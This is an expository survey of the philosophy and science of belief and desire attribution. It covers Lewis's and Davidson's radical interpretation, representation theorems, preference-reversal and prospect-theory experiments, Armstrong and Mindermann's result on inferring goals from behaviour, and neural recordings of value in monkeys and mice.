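In Jeffrey's theory, preferences do not fix unique probabilities, and this also affects what Karla's words mean. Suppose her preferences fit a probability of 0.6 for sentence A and 0.4 for sentence B, but fit the reverse equally well. If she holds a sentence true when its probability is above a half, she holds A true on the first assignment and B true on the second, and charity will favour different translations. Davidson compared this kind of freedom to the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius, but switching temperature scales never changes which of two days is warmer, whereas switching assignments here changes which sentence is more probable.

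Davidson and Lewis also disagree about what interpretation achieves. For Davidson, having certain beliefs and desires consists in being someone to whom an interpreter using these principles would attribute them. Lewis uses similar principles to identify states inside people. These states may be present even in someone whose behaviour gives an interpreter little evidence of them, so his account deals more easily with the paralysed man and the monk. Elliott blames Lewis's own 1974 paper for much of the confusion between the two views, because Lewis wrote it as part of a conversation with Davidson and later thought he had conceded too much.

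### Three worlds that Karl cannot tell apart

Lewis argued that typical causes and effects would not settle what Karl believes and wants. *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation* (Elliott 2021) works through his argument with numbers. It uses Jeffrey's theory, in which the value of an option is the probability-weighted average of the values of the worlds in which Karl takes it.

In three possible worlds, Karl has exactly the same experiences and behaves in exactly the same way all his life. In this example, the worlds differ only in how some distant strangers fare, whom Karl will never hear of. Each of the following interpretations gives every world a probability and a value.

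| The strangers are | Kind Karl: probability | Kind Karl: value | Gloomy Karl: probability | Gloomy Karl: value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| miserable | 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 | 7 |
| getting by | 0.2 | 6 | 0.3 | 7 |
| happy | 0.3 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| together | 0.6 | average 7 | 0.6 | average 7 |

For the kind Karl, the weighted values add up to 0.1 × 3 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.3 × 9 = 4.2. Dividing by the total probability of 0.6 gives an average of 7. For the gloomy Karl, they add up to 0.3 × 7 + 0.3 × 7 + 0 × 5 = 4.2, so the average is also 7. The kind Karl hopes that the strangers are happy and thinks this is the most likely of the three possibilities. The gloomy Karl rules out their being happy and would like that least.

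Nothing Karl does could show which description is correct. The three worlds are alike in everything he does and experiences, so any option he has and any evidence he gets is compatible with all of them or with none. They therefore affect his decisions only through their total probability and their average value, which are the same in both descriptions. Evidence that rules out some other worlds would multiply all three probabilities by the same number and leave the average at 7. The two Karls would behave the same way whatever happened to them, and would have done so even if their lives had gone differently.

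We can make the same kind of change to every such group of worlds. In each group, we move all the probability to one world in which all the emeralds nobody has looked at are blue, and give that world the group's old average value. *Representation theorems and the indeterminacy of mental content* uses this change to describe an ordinary person as certain that those emeralds are blue.

The argument treats Karl's beliefs and desires as a single state. If his brain realises them separately, we might learn more by considering people who have one without the other. A person with the kind Karl's beliefs and the gloomy Karl's desires would give the group an average value of 6 instead of 7. A person with the gloomy Karl's beliefs and the kind Karl's desires would give it an average of 4.5. People with these combinations might therefore make different choices, and those choices could show which description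 of Karl was correct.

Elliott finds another description that passes even this test. A perverse Karl has probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for the same worlds and values of 9, 6 and 3, so he expects misery and wants it. The average is again 7. This description swaps the roles of the happy and miserable worlds, so pairing either Karl's probabilities with the other's values gives an average of 5, and the test doesn't distinguish the two descriptions.

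The argument also assumes that Karl's basic values never change. If his beliefs affected how his values changed, different beliefs could eventually lead to different behaviour. For instance, believing that someone loved him might gradually make him care more about that person. Elliott doubts that people's values change systematically enough for this to remove the problem.

### Which contents are reasonable

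Lewis concluded that an interpretation must fit Karl's evidence and behaviour and also give him beliefs and desires that would be reasonable for someone who had lived his life. Everyday psychology limits what people can want for its own sake. For example, a basic craving for a saucer of mud would make no sense. It also limits which hypotheses people find plausible before they have any evidence, and it excludes very contrived contents, such as wanting a long life unless one was born on a Monday, and in that case wanting a life that lasts an even number of weeks.

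These limits mostly decide between interpretations that fit the facts equally well. Karl can have a bizarre desire if it fits the facts about him and people like him better than any ordinary desire would, but not if an ordinary one fits just as well. The limits therefore select the kind interpretation over the gloomy and perverse ones.

The philosopher Robert Williams has described some of the deviant interpretations that such limits must exclude. On a "bubble" interpretation, Karl thinks it very unlikely that anything happens outside his immediate surroundings, and doesn't care if it does. This can fit all his evidence and movements, because they occur inside the bubble. Another interpretation makes a woman an "option-fatalist", who is always certain that the thing she actually does is the only thing she can do. Whatever she does is then the best of the options she believes she has, because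 it is the only one.

The option-fatalist also shows why we cannot identify a person's options first. They depend on her beliefs, as Tony's did when he thought the restaurant was closed, and we have not yet found those beliefs. Elliott therefore works out her options, beliefs and desires together. A woman who began with reasonable expectations and had a normal life would have plenty of evidence that she can do more than one thing, so she would not be an option-fatalist. Elliott can conclude this without knowing exactly what she experienced.

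Lewis wrote very little about what makes an attitude reasonable. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson cite Eriksson and Hájek's worry that three charitable people with different beliefs and desires would interpret Karla in three different ways. Lewis could reply that the standard of reasonableness comes from the psychology people share, not from each interpreter's own opinions, but this reply is hard to assess without knowing what the standard is.

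The solution also has an odd consequence. Elliott compares the limits on content to the choice of a zero point for temperature, which we need because many scales fit the facts about heat. But choosing a different zero point doesn't change how hot anything is, whereas wishing strangers well is a different attitude from wishing them harm. If reasonableness decides between the kind Karl and the perverse one, then Karl's evidence, his behaviour and the organisation of his brain could all be the same under either description. Someone who thinks that a person's kindness is a fact about that person alone will find this hard to accept.

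### Whether the theorems can help

Representation theorems derive credences and utilities from preferences, so they seem to offer a way to avoid appealing to reasonableness. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that the theorems can't do this for a radical interpreter, who has to exclude every wrong interpretation without assuming any mental facts at the start. They claim that every existing theorem fails in at least one of three ways.

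| Problem | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Underdetermined | several sets of credences fit the preferences | Jeffrey's theory |
| Inapplicable | ordinary people do not meet the conditions | Savage's theory |
| Inaccessible | the interpreter needs mental facts that behaviour does not reveal | adding Karla's comparisons of confidence to her preferences |

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson are not satisfied with Gaifman and Liu's improvement to Savage's theory. It needs only two constant acts, but suppose Karla thinks that a meteorite might soon kill everyone. She must still rank an act that has the same outcome whether the meteorite strikes or humanity survives for another 200,000 years. It is hard to believe that she must be able to do this to have any beliefs or desires.

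To explain what it is to have beliefs and desires, a theorem's conditions must be weak enough for everyone with beliefs and desires to meet them, yet strong enough to leave only one interpretation. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson admit that they have not ruled out every possible theory, but they see little hope of finding one that meets both requirements.

They present this as an objection to both Lewis and Davidson. Elliott replies that Lewis never relied on the theorems. Lewis had no reason to require the rich preferences that guarantee unique credences, because he did not try to derive beliefs from preferences alone.

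Elliott also rejects the assumption that we could get someone's preferences from their choices. Karl is cycling along a two-lane path when he sees another cyclist coming towards him in the wrong lane. He would most like to change lanes, then to continue and let the other cyclist go round him, and he would least like to stop. To find out how he ranks continuing and stopping, we would normally ask what he would do if he could not change lanes. If he didn't know he couldn't change lanes, he would still try. If he discovered that he couldn't, he might conclude that the other cyclist couldn't either, and stop. His choice would then be the opposite of his actual preference, because taking away an option has changed what he believes.

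Learning that a café has run out of coffee is unlikely to change how anyone feels about tea and juice. But the theorems require preferences among huge numbers of options, and a person who learned that all but two had disappeared would have to revise much of what she believed about the world. Lewis's interpreter asks instead how Karl would behave after different experiences, but an experience that removes an option usually gives him other information too. Elliott therefore thinks that evidence and behaviour leave even more undetermined than Lewis's argument showed, and that they may not determine Karl's preferences among the things he can actually do.

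Elliott argues convincingly that Hattiangadi and Stefánsson have attributed the wrong argument to Lewis. But Elliott's reply relies more on reasonableness, the part of the account that Lewis explained least. Lewis thought that if very different interpretations of Karl still fitted the constraints, we must have overlooked other constraints. That may be true, but nobody has yet stated constraints that leave only one interpretation, or only interpretations whose differences don't matter.

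### Separating goals from mistakes

Lewis assumes that Karl does what has the highest expected utility, or something close to it. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann dropped this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), which is about computer programs designed to infer what people want from what they do. Since people make mistakes, such a program has to infer both their goals and how well they pursue them.

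Armstrong and Mindermann represent an agent's behaviour by a policy π, which specifies what it does in every situation. A reward function *R* represents its goals, and a planner *p* represents how it gets from goals to behaviour, including all its mistakes, so that *p*(*R*) = π. Even someone who watched the agent in every possible situation would learn only π. For any reward function, there is a planner that turns it into π, because we can always choose one that produces π regardless of the goals.

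Suppose the walker takes an umbrella whenever rain is likely. At least three explanations fit.

| What she wants | How she chooses | What she does when rain is likely |
|---|---|---|
| to stay dry | picks the best act for her goal | takes the umbrella |
| to get wet | picks the worst act for her goal | takes the umbrella |
| nothing | follows a fixed rule about umbrellas | takes the umbrella |

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour is not enough to identify their goals. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the goals and the planner. Any such program must contain enough information to produce the walker's behaviour. A program that gives her no goals and just lists the behaviour needs hardly anything more, so it is almost as short as possible. Reversing both her goals and the way she pursues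 them also adds very little to a program's length. A correct description of a human being, with many desires and particular weaknesses, may well be longer than these absurd ones.

They concluded that we need assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and that observing behaviour cannot provide them. Everyday psychology provides some, including that people usually do what they think will get them what they want. This rules out a walker who always wants to get wet and always fails. Lewis's interpreter can also examine the walker's brain. If she has no goals and only follows a rule, her brain may lack any state that would change her other choices if she stopped minding the rain. But finding such a state would not by itself show whether she wants to be dry or wet. To tell which, the interpreter still has to assume that desires usually lead people towards what they want.

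## What choice experiments show about utilities and decision weights

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that any goal is compatible with any behaviour if we make no assumptions about mistakes. Experimenters usually assume more, for example that people prefer more money to less, and can then test whether utility behaves like a measurable quantity. A table has the same length whether we use a ruler or a tape measure. Similarly, if two bets have definite utilities for someone, she should rank them in the same order whether she chooses between them or puts a price on each.

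### Choosing one bet and asking more for the other

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, tested this with pairs of bets that had nearly the same average payoff. One pair was:

| | If you win | If you lose | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 99% chance of gaining $4 | 1% chance of losing $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% chance of gaining $16 | 67% chance of losing $2 | $3.94 |

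In the first experiment, 173 male students said which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they imagined owning a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. A student who chooses the safer bet should ask more for it, but 127 of the students (73%) asked more for the long shot every time they had chosen the safer bet. Most students (83%) never chose the long shot and then asked more for the safer bet.

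The students in this experiment had no money at stake. In another experiment, 14 students played the bets for real money. They made each choice three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before the third time. Six of them still reversed every time they had chosen the safer bet, and five did so some of the time.

Expected utility theory allows some differences between choices and buying prices, because someone who has paid for a bet is poorer when she plays it. It allows none between choices and selling prices, yet Lichtenstein and Slovic found more reversals with selling prices than with buying prices.

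Their explanation is that when people price a bet, they start from the amount they could win and lower it to allow for the odds and the possible loss. They don't lower it enough, so they overprice long shots much more than bets they will almost certainly win. When they choose between two bets, they have no such starting point and can compare the odds directly. An experiment with 49 pairs of bets supports this. Students chose the safer bet 73% of the time when the long shot carried the larger possible loss, but only 34% when it carried the smaller one. The difference in losses had no such effect on prices, which depended on how much more the long shot could win. That difference in winnings had no effect on the choices.

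Lichtenstein and Slovic also tried to talk 11 students out of their reversals. If persuasion failed, they described how someone could exploit such a student. The student buys the long shot at the high price he put on it, swaps it for the safer bet, which he prefers, and sells the safer bet at the low price he put on it. He ends up with neither bet and less money, and the cycle can start again. Six students changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more did after hearing about this scheme. The other two insisted that their answers showed how they really felt. So most of the students accepted that at least one of their answers needed correcting, but that doesn't show which original answer was closer to their real preference.

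The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that the psychologists' methods had produced the preference reversals. *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) reports their experiments, which they "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". The reversals persisted despite stronger incentives and stricter controls. Collins and James (2015) note that James Cox and Grether made reversals less common in 1996.

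### Whether careless answers could explain the reversals

Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether the students had one real preference and sometimes reported it wrongly. In their model, *p* is the probability that a student really prefers the safer bet, and choices and prices have separate error rates. The observed answers determine the value of *p*(1 − *p*), which can't be greater than ½ × ½ = 0.25. The three experiments gave 0.295, 0.315 and 0.270, so no value of *p* fits any of them.

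This rules out only errors that are equally likely whichever bet the student really prefers. People might make more mistakes with some bets than with others. To test that idea, we need a theory of how utility relates to choices that vary.

People often choose differently when offered the same gamble more than once. In a 1951 study by Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee, people repeatedly accepted or refused a gamble with a one-third chance of losing 5 cents and a two-thirds chance of winning an amount that varied. One person always refused when the prize was 5 or 7 cents and always accepted when it was 16 cents. For prizes in between, the acceptance rate rose steadily from 7% to 93%.

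Random utility models describe this by adding a random amount to the utility of each option whenever the person chooses. She takes the option with the higher total, so her utilities determine only how likely she is to choose each one. In the most common version, called the logit model, the chance that the walker chooses coffee over tea is

*P*(coffee) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*u*(coffee) − *u*(tea)) / *s*)),

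where e is about 2.718 and *s* measures how large the random amounts tend to be. If *s* is 1 and the two drinks have equal utility, she chooses coffee half the time. If coffee is better by 1, she chooses it 73% of the time, and if it is better by 2, 88%. Doubling all the utilities and *s* leaves these chances the same, so her choices reveal only how large the differences are compared with the random part.

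The model makes predictions that a simple ranking doesn't. If she chooses coffee over tea 73% of the time and tea over juice 73% of the time, she should choose coffee over juice 88% of the time. If she does, we have some evidence for a stable quantity behind her varying choices.

The random part can represent moment-to-moment changes in what a person wants, errors in judging what she wants, or a preference for mixing her choices. Adeney tested the last possibility in an experiment preregistered in June 2025. Fewer than 15% of observations fitted a preference for mixtures, while about 75% fitted random choice.

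Strength of preference is hard to infer from these frequencies because some options are easier to compare than others. Almost everyone offered £10 or £10.01 will take the extra penny, but someone may keep changing her mind about two holidays even if one is worth £50 more to her. A logit model fitted to such choices would give a larger utility difference between the two sums of money than between the two holidays.

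### Two ways of finding what a bet is worth

Random choice can also make people with consistent preferences look systematically inconsistent. Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, imagine 100 people who each choose a safer bet over a long shot half the time. There is a guaranteed sum of money that each person would choose over either bet half the time. When offered a larger guaranteed sum, they choose the long shot over it 27% of the time but the safer bet over it only 7% of the time, because they are less sure what the long shot is worth.

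Suppose each person makes all three choices once. The chance that someone chooses the long shot over the sum, the sum over the safer bet, and the safer bet over the long shot is 0.27 × 0.93 × 0.5, or about 13%. The chance of the opposite pattern is 0.07 × 0.73 × 0.5, or about 3%. An experimenter would see the first pattern about five times as often as the second and might conclude that people's preferences are intransitive, although nobody's underlying preferences are.

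Loomes and Pogrebna therefore repeated each choice several times. In their second experiment, 184 people chose between an 80% chance of £12 and a 25% chance of £50 on eight occasions. They also chose between each bet and various certain sums, four times for each sum. From these choices, Loomes and Pogrebna estimated the sum each person would choose over the bet half the time. They also asked everyone to state the value of each bet by moving a slider, which always started at zero. The instructions did not mention buying or selling.

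| | Average value inferred from choices | Average value stated directly |
|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of £12 | £8.18 | £8.87 |
| 25% chance of £50 | £6.55 | £18.32 |

Only 13 people had a reversal when their values were inferred from choices, compared with 118 when they stated their values directly. All but one person in each group reversed in the usual direction. Of the 117 who did so with stated values, 85 valued the long shot at more than £12 but all eight times chose a bet that could pay at most £12.

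These results make it unlikely that reversals come mainly from intransitive preferences or from random choice alone. They support the conclusion Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman reached in *The causes of preference reversal* (1990) that reversals happen mainly because people tend to overprice long shots. Random choice may still contribute. In *Preference Reversals*, Alós-Ferrer, Granić and colleagues (2015) found that people took longer over choices that turned out to be part of a reversal. The researchers attribute this to both overpricing and imprecise evaluation. People presumably hesitate when two bets seem almost equally good, and a small overpricing is then enough to reverse the order.

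### Constructed preferences and biased measurements

Psychologists have drawn the more radical conclusion from such results that people often don't already have a preference and construct one in response to the question. (This view is separate from constructivism about credences and utilities.) The alternative is that people have stable preferences that some methods measure badly.

Loomes and Pogrebna's results give each side some support. People who stated a high value for one long shot also tended to state a high value for another. The rank correlation was 0.915, where 1 would mean that both bets put the 184 people in the same order. But the correlation between people's stated values for a long shot and the values inferred from their choices about the same bet was only 0.165. If stating a value just added £12 to everyone's real value, both tasks would put people in the same order. The answers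 within each task seem to reflect something stable, but answers to the two tasks seem to reflect largely different things.

Loomes and Pogrebna take no position on which answers show people's true preferences. Economists often treat choices as the standard because most decision theories start from choices between two options, but that isn't evidence that choices show true preferences better than other answers do.

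*Valuations Under Tradeoff Complexity* (Shubatt and Yang, 2026) is the most detailed recent defence of stable preferences. Shubatt and Yang asked 252 people to value pairs of bets with the same average payoff. In one pair, the riskier bet gave a 2% chance of $30 and the safer one a 20% chance of $3. In another, the bets were an 18% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $27. People valued the bets in four formats. For example, they might say what prize at a 20% chance would be as good as the bet, or what chance of winning $30 would be.

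| People state the value as | Majority favours, when the riskier bet has a 2% or 4% chance | Majority favours, when it has a 16% or 18% chance |
|---|---|---|
| a prize won with a 20% chance | riskier bet | safer bet |
| a prize won with a 50% chance | riskier bet | riskier bet |
| a chance of winning $30 | safer bet | riskier bet |
| a chance of winning $40 | safer bet | safer bet |

Anyone who prefers larger prizes and better chances should rank the bets the same way in all four formats, but each format produced a different pattern of rankings. For the pair with a 2% chance of $30, 66% of people ranked the bets one way in the first format and the other way in the third. Independent random errors can't explain this, because if each format is more likely than not to show a person's real ranking, such errors would make two formats disagree no more than half the time.

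Shubatt and Yang explain the pattern by how hard the comparisons are. When someone has to say what prize, at a 20% chance, would be as good as a 2% chance of $30, she can see that the answer is between nothing and $30. She finds it hard to be more exact, so she picks something near the middle of the range she is unsure about. That is too high, since a $3 prize would give the same average payoff. The safer bet is already a 20% chance of $3, so she values it correctly and ranks it below the riskier bet. In the third format, she has to say what chance of $30 is as good as a 20% chance of $3. The riskier bet is already a chance of $30, so it is now the easy one to value, and she overvalues the safer bet.

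Shubatt and Yang's model adds one number to ordinary expected utility, which sets how quickly comparisons become difficult. The model reproduces the four patterns in the table without a separate preference for each format, which is a good reason to take it seriously. But Shubatt and Yang assume that preferences are stable. Their experiment shows only that people can't have both stable preferences and errors that balance out, so someone who thinks people construct their preferences can accept the same data.

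The two views differ more clearly in what they recommend. If the answers reflect a stable preference, we can look for better ways to measure it. Shubatt and Yang suggest comparing valuations that are equally difficult, because the same error should then affect both. For example, suppose two bets are equally hard to compare with the prices, and someone values one more highly. We can learn about her preferences from the difference even if both values are wrong.

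### Weights in place of probabilities

The experiments so far concern the utility of a whole bet. Others have examined the two parts of the expected utility formula separately, and the best-known result is that people seem to replace the probabilities with different numbers. In prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky introduced in 1979, these numbers are called decision weights. The value of a gamble with one prize *x* and a probability *p* of winning it is

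*V* = *w*(*p*) · *v*(*x*),

where *v* gives the value of a gain or loss from the person's current position, and *w* turns the probability into a weight. In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman estimated both functions from the valuations of 25 graduate students. For gains, the typical results were

*v*(*x*) = *x*^0.88 and *w*(*p*) = *p*^0.61 / (*p*^0.61 + (1 − *p*)^0.61)^(1/0.61).

The second formula gives these weights:

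| Probability | 1% | 5% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision weight | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.91 |

The weights form a reversed S when plotted against probability. People give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. Raising a probability from 0 to 1% adds 0.06 to its weight, and raising it from 99% to 100% adds 0.09, but an extra percentage point in the middle of the scale adds only about 0.005.

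A 5% chance of winning £100 has a value of about 7.6, because the prize has a value of 100^0.88, or about 57.5, and the 5% probability has a weight of 0.13. A certain gain of £10 has the same value, so a person with these weights would pay up to about £10 for a gamble that is worth £5 on average. She would pay only about £77 for a 95% chance of winning £100, which is worth £95 on average.

Tversky and Kahneman's estimates for losses are similar, except that losses count 2.25 times as much as gains and the exponent in the weighting formula is 0.69. The same person would pay about £8 to avoid a 5% chance of losing £100, and about £83 to avoid a 95% chance. She therefore takes risks when gains are unlikely or losses are likely, and avoids risks when gains are likely or losses are unlikely. Economists call this the fourfold pattern. The blog Data Colada estimates that dozens of studies, possibly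 hundreds, have replicated the pattern for unlikely gains and losses.

For gambles with several prizes, the 1992 version assigns weights to the prizes from best to worst. The best prize gets the weight of its own probability. Each later prize gets the weight of the chance of winning at least that much, minus the weights already assigned. Suppose a gamble gives a 10% chance of £100, a 40% chance of £50 and otherwise nothing. The £100 gets 0.19, the weight of a 10% chance. The chance of winning at least £50 is 50%, which has a weight of 0.42, so the £50 gets 0.42 − 0.19 = 0.23. The gamble is then worth about as much as £27 for certain, while its average payoff is £30.

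### What the weighting curve measures

Decision weights are hard to interpret as degrees of belief, because an outcome's weight depends on how it ranks among the possible outcomes as well as on its probability. A 10% chance has a weight of 0.19 if it leads to the best prize, but only 0.05 if it leads to a middling prize, with a 45% chance of something better and a 45% chance of something worse. The person has been told that the chance is 10% in both cases and presumably believes it. With a fair coin, heads has a weight of 0.42 if she bets on heads, and tails has a weight of 0.42 if she bets on tails. These weights add up to only 0.84, though she doesn't doubt that one of the two will come up.

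Measuring her credences with the expected utility formula would therefore produce errors. If her credence in rain were 0.05 and we knew how much she valued each prize, we would infer a credence of 0.13 from her price for a bet on rain.

The weights could instead express an attitude to risk. Someone might care especially about the best and worst possible outcomes because she enjoys hoping for the best and dreads the worst. The curve would then describe something she wants besides the prizes, and it could be as stable as her other tastes.

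A third possibility is that she tries to work out what the gamble is worth but does so imprecisely. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, tested this by removing the risk. Participants valued ordinary lotteries, such as a 10% chance of $25, and "mirrors" of them, such as 10% of $25 for certain. This mirror is worth exactly $2.50, but Oprea presented it in parts so that it looked like the lottery. On average, people overvalued mirrors that paid a small percentage and undervalued those that paid a large one, much as they did with lotteries. Participants who showed this pattern more strongly for mirrors also tended to show it more strongly for lotteries. Since mirrors involve no risk, attitudes to risk can't explain how people value them. Oprea concluded that much of the behaviour behind prospect theory comes from the difficulty of valuing something with several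 parts.

Banki and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, argue that most participants misunderstood the task. In their reanalysis, 75% of participants made mistakes on the comprehension questions. These participants were also 5 to 10 times as likely as people in earlier studies to choose options that were worse in every respect. Confused answers alone can produce the fourfold pattern. If the possible answers go from $0 to $25, a random answer is far more likely to be too high than too low for a mirror worth $2.50, and the reverse for a mirror worth $22.50. According to Banki and colleagues, the participants who probably understood the task valued mirrors correctly and still valued lotteries as prospect theory predicts.

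Oprea replied in March 2025 that the questions were meant to train participants, and that the results still hold on average among those who answered them correctly. Both sides may be right about the data, because if most of these participants gave the exact value of a mirror and a few were far off, the typical answer would be correct and the average would still show the pattern. In a shorter reply to Data Colada, Oprea adds that the paper doesn't reject prospect theory, which was always meant to describe what people do, and that the question is what produces that behaviour.

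Banki and colleagues make a good case that the mirrors can't explain the whole curve. If someone values 10% of $25 at $2.50 but pays more than that for a 10% chance of $25, the risk itself seems to matter to her. But the participants who passed the questions were a minority and may have been unusually careful or good at arithmetic. Many participants in other lottery experiments may be more like those who didn't pass.

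Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, also found evidence that imprecision matters, without using mirrors. They asked people how sure they were that they had made the best decision for themselves. Those who were less sure responded less to changes in probability, and making the problem more complex also made people respond less. Enke and Graeber suggest that people who are confused by probabilities treat them as closer to 50:50. They give the example of Barack Obama, who told his advisers "This is 50:50" after they put the chance that Osama bin Laden was in a certain compound at anything from 30% to 95%.

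Suppose someone moves each probability a fifth of the way towards one half, so that a 5% chance becomes 14% and a 95% chance becomes 86%. The 14% is close to Tversky and Kahneman's weight of 0.13, but the 86% is well above their 0.79. A 50% chance would keep a weight of 0.5, whereas their curve gives 0.42. This kind of confusion can therefore explain why the curve is too flat in the middle, but something else, such as a dislike of risk, must explain why most of it is so low.

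Shubatt and Yang discuss a test that bears on whether the weights belong to the probabilities. A person first says what certain sum is as good to her as a 10% chance of $30. We then multiply every chance by 0.2 and ask what prize would make a 20% chance of winning it as good as a 2% chance of $30. Under expected utility theory, both answers should be the same. With Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, the first should be about $4.40 and the second about $8, because their curve gives 2% more weight relative to 20% than it gives 10% relative to 100%. In experiments of this kind, McGranaghan and colleagues found that the two answers were about the same on average. People overvalued small chances and undervalued large ones in both versions.

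The answers are a serious problem for the view that people use the same weighting curve in every task. They fit a model in which people find certain comparisons hard and give answers near the middle, since multiplying all the chances by the same number doesn't change which prizes are clearly too high or too low. Shubatt and Yang also report that the fourfold pattern is weaker when people choose between options than when they state values. They point to features of the data that their model, which combines expected utility with imprecision, can't reproduce.

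The curve is still a useful summary of how people value simple gambles in terms of guaranteed sums of money. But if a person gives a 5% chance a weight of 0.13 in such a task, we can't expect them to give it the same weight in every other decision.

### Pleasure and the utility that guides choice

Jeremy Bentham and other early utilitarians used "utility" for pleasure and the absence of pain. If pleasure and pain guide our choices, as they believed, we could check the utilities in a decision model against what people feel. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, separate two meanings of the word. Decision utility is an outcome's weight in a decision, which we infer from choices. Experienced utility is how good or bad the outcome feels, which people can report from moment to moment (instant utility) or afterwards (remembered utility).

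*When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) reports an experiment in which 32 students went through two trials. In the short trial, they kept one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. The long trial, with the other hand, began the same way but continued for another 30 seconds while the water warmed gradually to 15 °C. The extra 30 seconds were still painful, though less so for most of them. The students then chose which trial to repeat, and 22 of the 32 chose the long one.

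The long trial contains all the pain of the short trial and some more. Suppose the water at 14 °C causes 8 units of discomfort a second, and the discomfort falls steadily from 8 to 6 in the last 30 seconds of the long trial. The short trial then adds up to 480 units and the long one to 690. But people seem to remember such experiences mostly by their worst and final moments and to give little weight to their length. If the remembered discomfort is the average of those two moments, it is (8 + 8) / 2 = 8 for the short trial and (8 + 6) / 2 = 7 for the long one, so people remember the long trial as less bad.

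A utility function that fits the students' choices must rank the long trial above the short one, even though the students felt more total pain in the long trial. So we can't infer how much pain an outcome involves from someone choosing it, even when pain seems to be the only thing at stake. The experiment also gives a reason to ask people how they feel during an experience, because a report made afterwards can leave out most of its duration.

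The students' choice does not refute the idea that people try to feel as little pain as possible. The students may have wanted exactly that but misremembered which trial hurt more, just as Tony wanted to eat at Pizza Vesuvio but wrongly believed it was closed. In that case, their utilities were about felt pain and only their beliefs were mistaken. Or a student might have wanted the experience to end well and thought this worth some extra discomfort, in which case the choice involved no mistake. The choice alone fits both explanations. We could learn more by telling the students that the long trial is the short one with 30 painful seconds added, and asking them to choose again. Those who had only misremembered should switch to the short trial.

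A better reason not to equate utility with pleasure is that people want things they will never experience, such as the happiness of Wentworth's distant strangers. Someone who leaves money to a charity in her will may enjoy thinking about the result, but she would not take a pill that gave her the same enjoyment instead of leaving the money.

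## Whether the brain encodes utilities and probabilities

When people choose one bet but put a higher price on another, their behaviour doesn't show which answer, if either, reflects a stable preference. Neuroscientists have looked for more direct evidence by recording brain activity while animals and people choose. (Gul and Pesendorfer consider such evidence irrelevant to economics, and Dietrich and List, who think preferences are real, also reject explanations of choice in terms of brain processes.)

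A brain cell that fires faster when more juice is on offer may encode utility, or it may respond to the picture that announces the juice, the animal's attention, or its upcoming movement. A cell that encodes utility should fire at the same rate for any two options the animal finds equally good, even if one is juice and the other is food. Its rate should not depend on what the options look like or how the animal has to move to get them. If the animal uses the signal to choose, altering it should change the animal's choices.

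### An exchange rate between two juices

According to WashU Medicine, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad published the first concrete evidence of such a signal in 2006. They recorded from single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area just above the eyes, while monkeys chose between different amounts of two juices. A monkey that prefers juice A to juice B will still take B if offered enough of it, so its choices show how much B it will accept in place of a given amount of A.

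*Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* (Rustichini, Conen and colleagues, 2017) explains how to find this rate. In one session, a monkey usually chose six drops of B over one drop of A, but only sometimes chose three drops of B over one. The researchers plotted how often it chose B against the ratio of B to A and fitted an S-shaped curve. The curve crossed 50% at a ratio of 4.1, so one drop of A was worth 4.1 drops of B to the monkey.

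Researchers then compare this number with firing rates. Experiments of this kind have found three groups of cells. Some follow the value of one of the juices on offer, some follow which juice the monkey chooses, and some follow the value of the chosen juice. A cell in the first group responds to only one juice, so it might be following only the amount of that juice. Cells that follow the chosen value give a better test because they respond to both juices. Suppose such a cell fires 5 times a second at rest and 2 more times a second for each unit of what it encodes.

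| The monkey takes | Value in drops of B | Firing rate if the cell follows value | Firing rate if it follows the number of drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 drop of A | 4.1 | 13.2 | 7 |
| 4 drops of B | 4 | 13 | 13 |
| 2 drops of A | 8.2 | 21.4 | 9 |
| 8 drops of B | 8 | 21 | 21 |

If the cell's firing rate depends on value, it is almost the same for one drop of A as for four drops of B. The exchange rate comes from the monkey's choices, so it isn't fitted to the cell's activity.

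Padoa-Schioppa and Assad also found that these cells encoded value regardless of which juice was on the left and which way the monkey had to move. Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, found the same groups of cells in mice, but their encoding depended on where each option was.

Later experiments made it harder to explain the signals by taste or amount. In *Orbitofrontal signals for two-component choice options comply with indifference curves* (2019), Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz offered monkeys combinations of two juices, so that more of one could make up for less of the other. The neural signals fitted the curves connecting the combinations that the monkeys found equally good. Their second experiment, reported in *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex* (2021), used the fact that animals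 tire of some juices faster than others. As the monkeys drank, their choices moved away from the juice they were tiring of, and the neural responses tracked this change in value. *Reward specific satiety and motivation* (Rolls, 2025) describes similar cells whose response to the taste, sight or smell of a food falls as the animal eats its fill of it.

Brain imaging points to a similar region in people. According to *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, a review that questions whether people have a common scale of value, activity there varies with the value of money, smells, tastes, faces and natural scenes. It also varies with the rate at which people exchange money for a look at an attractive face.

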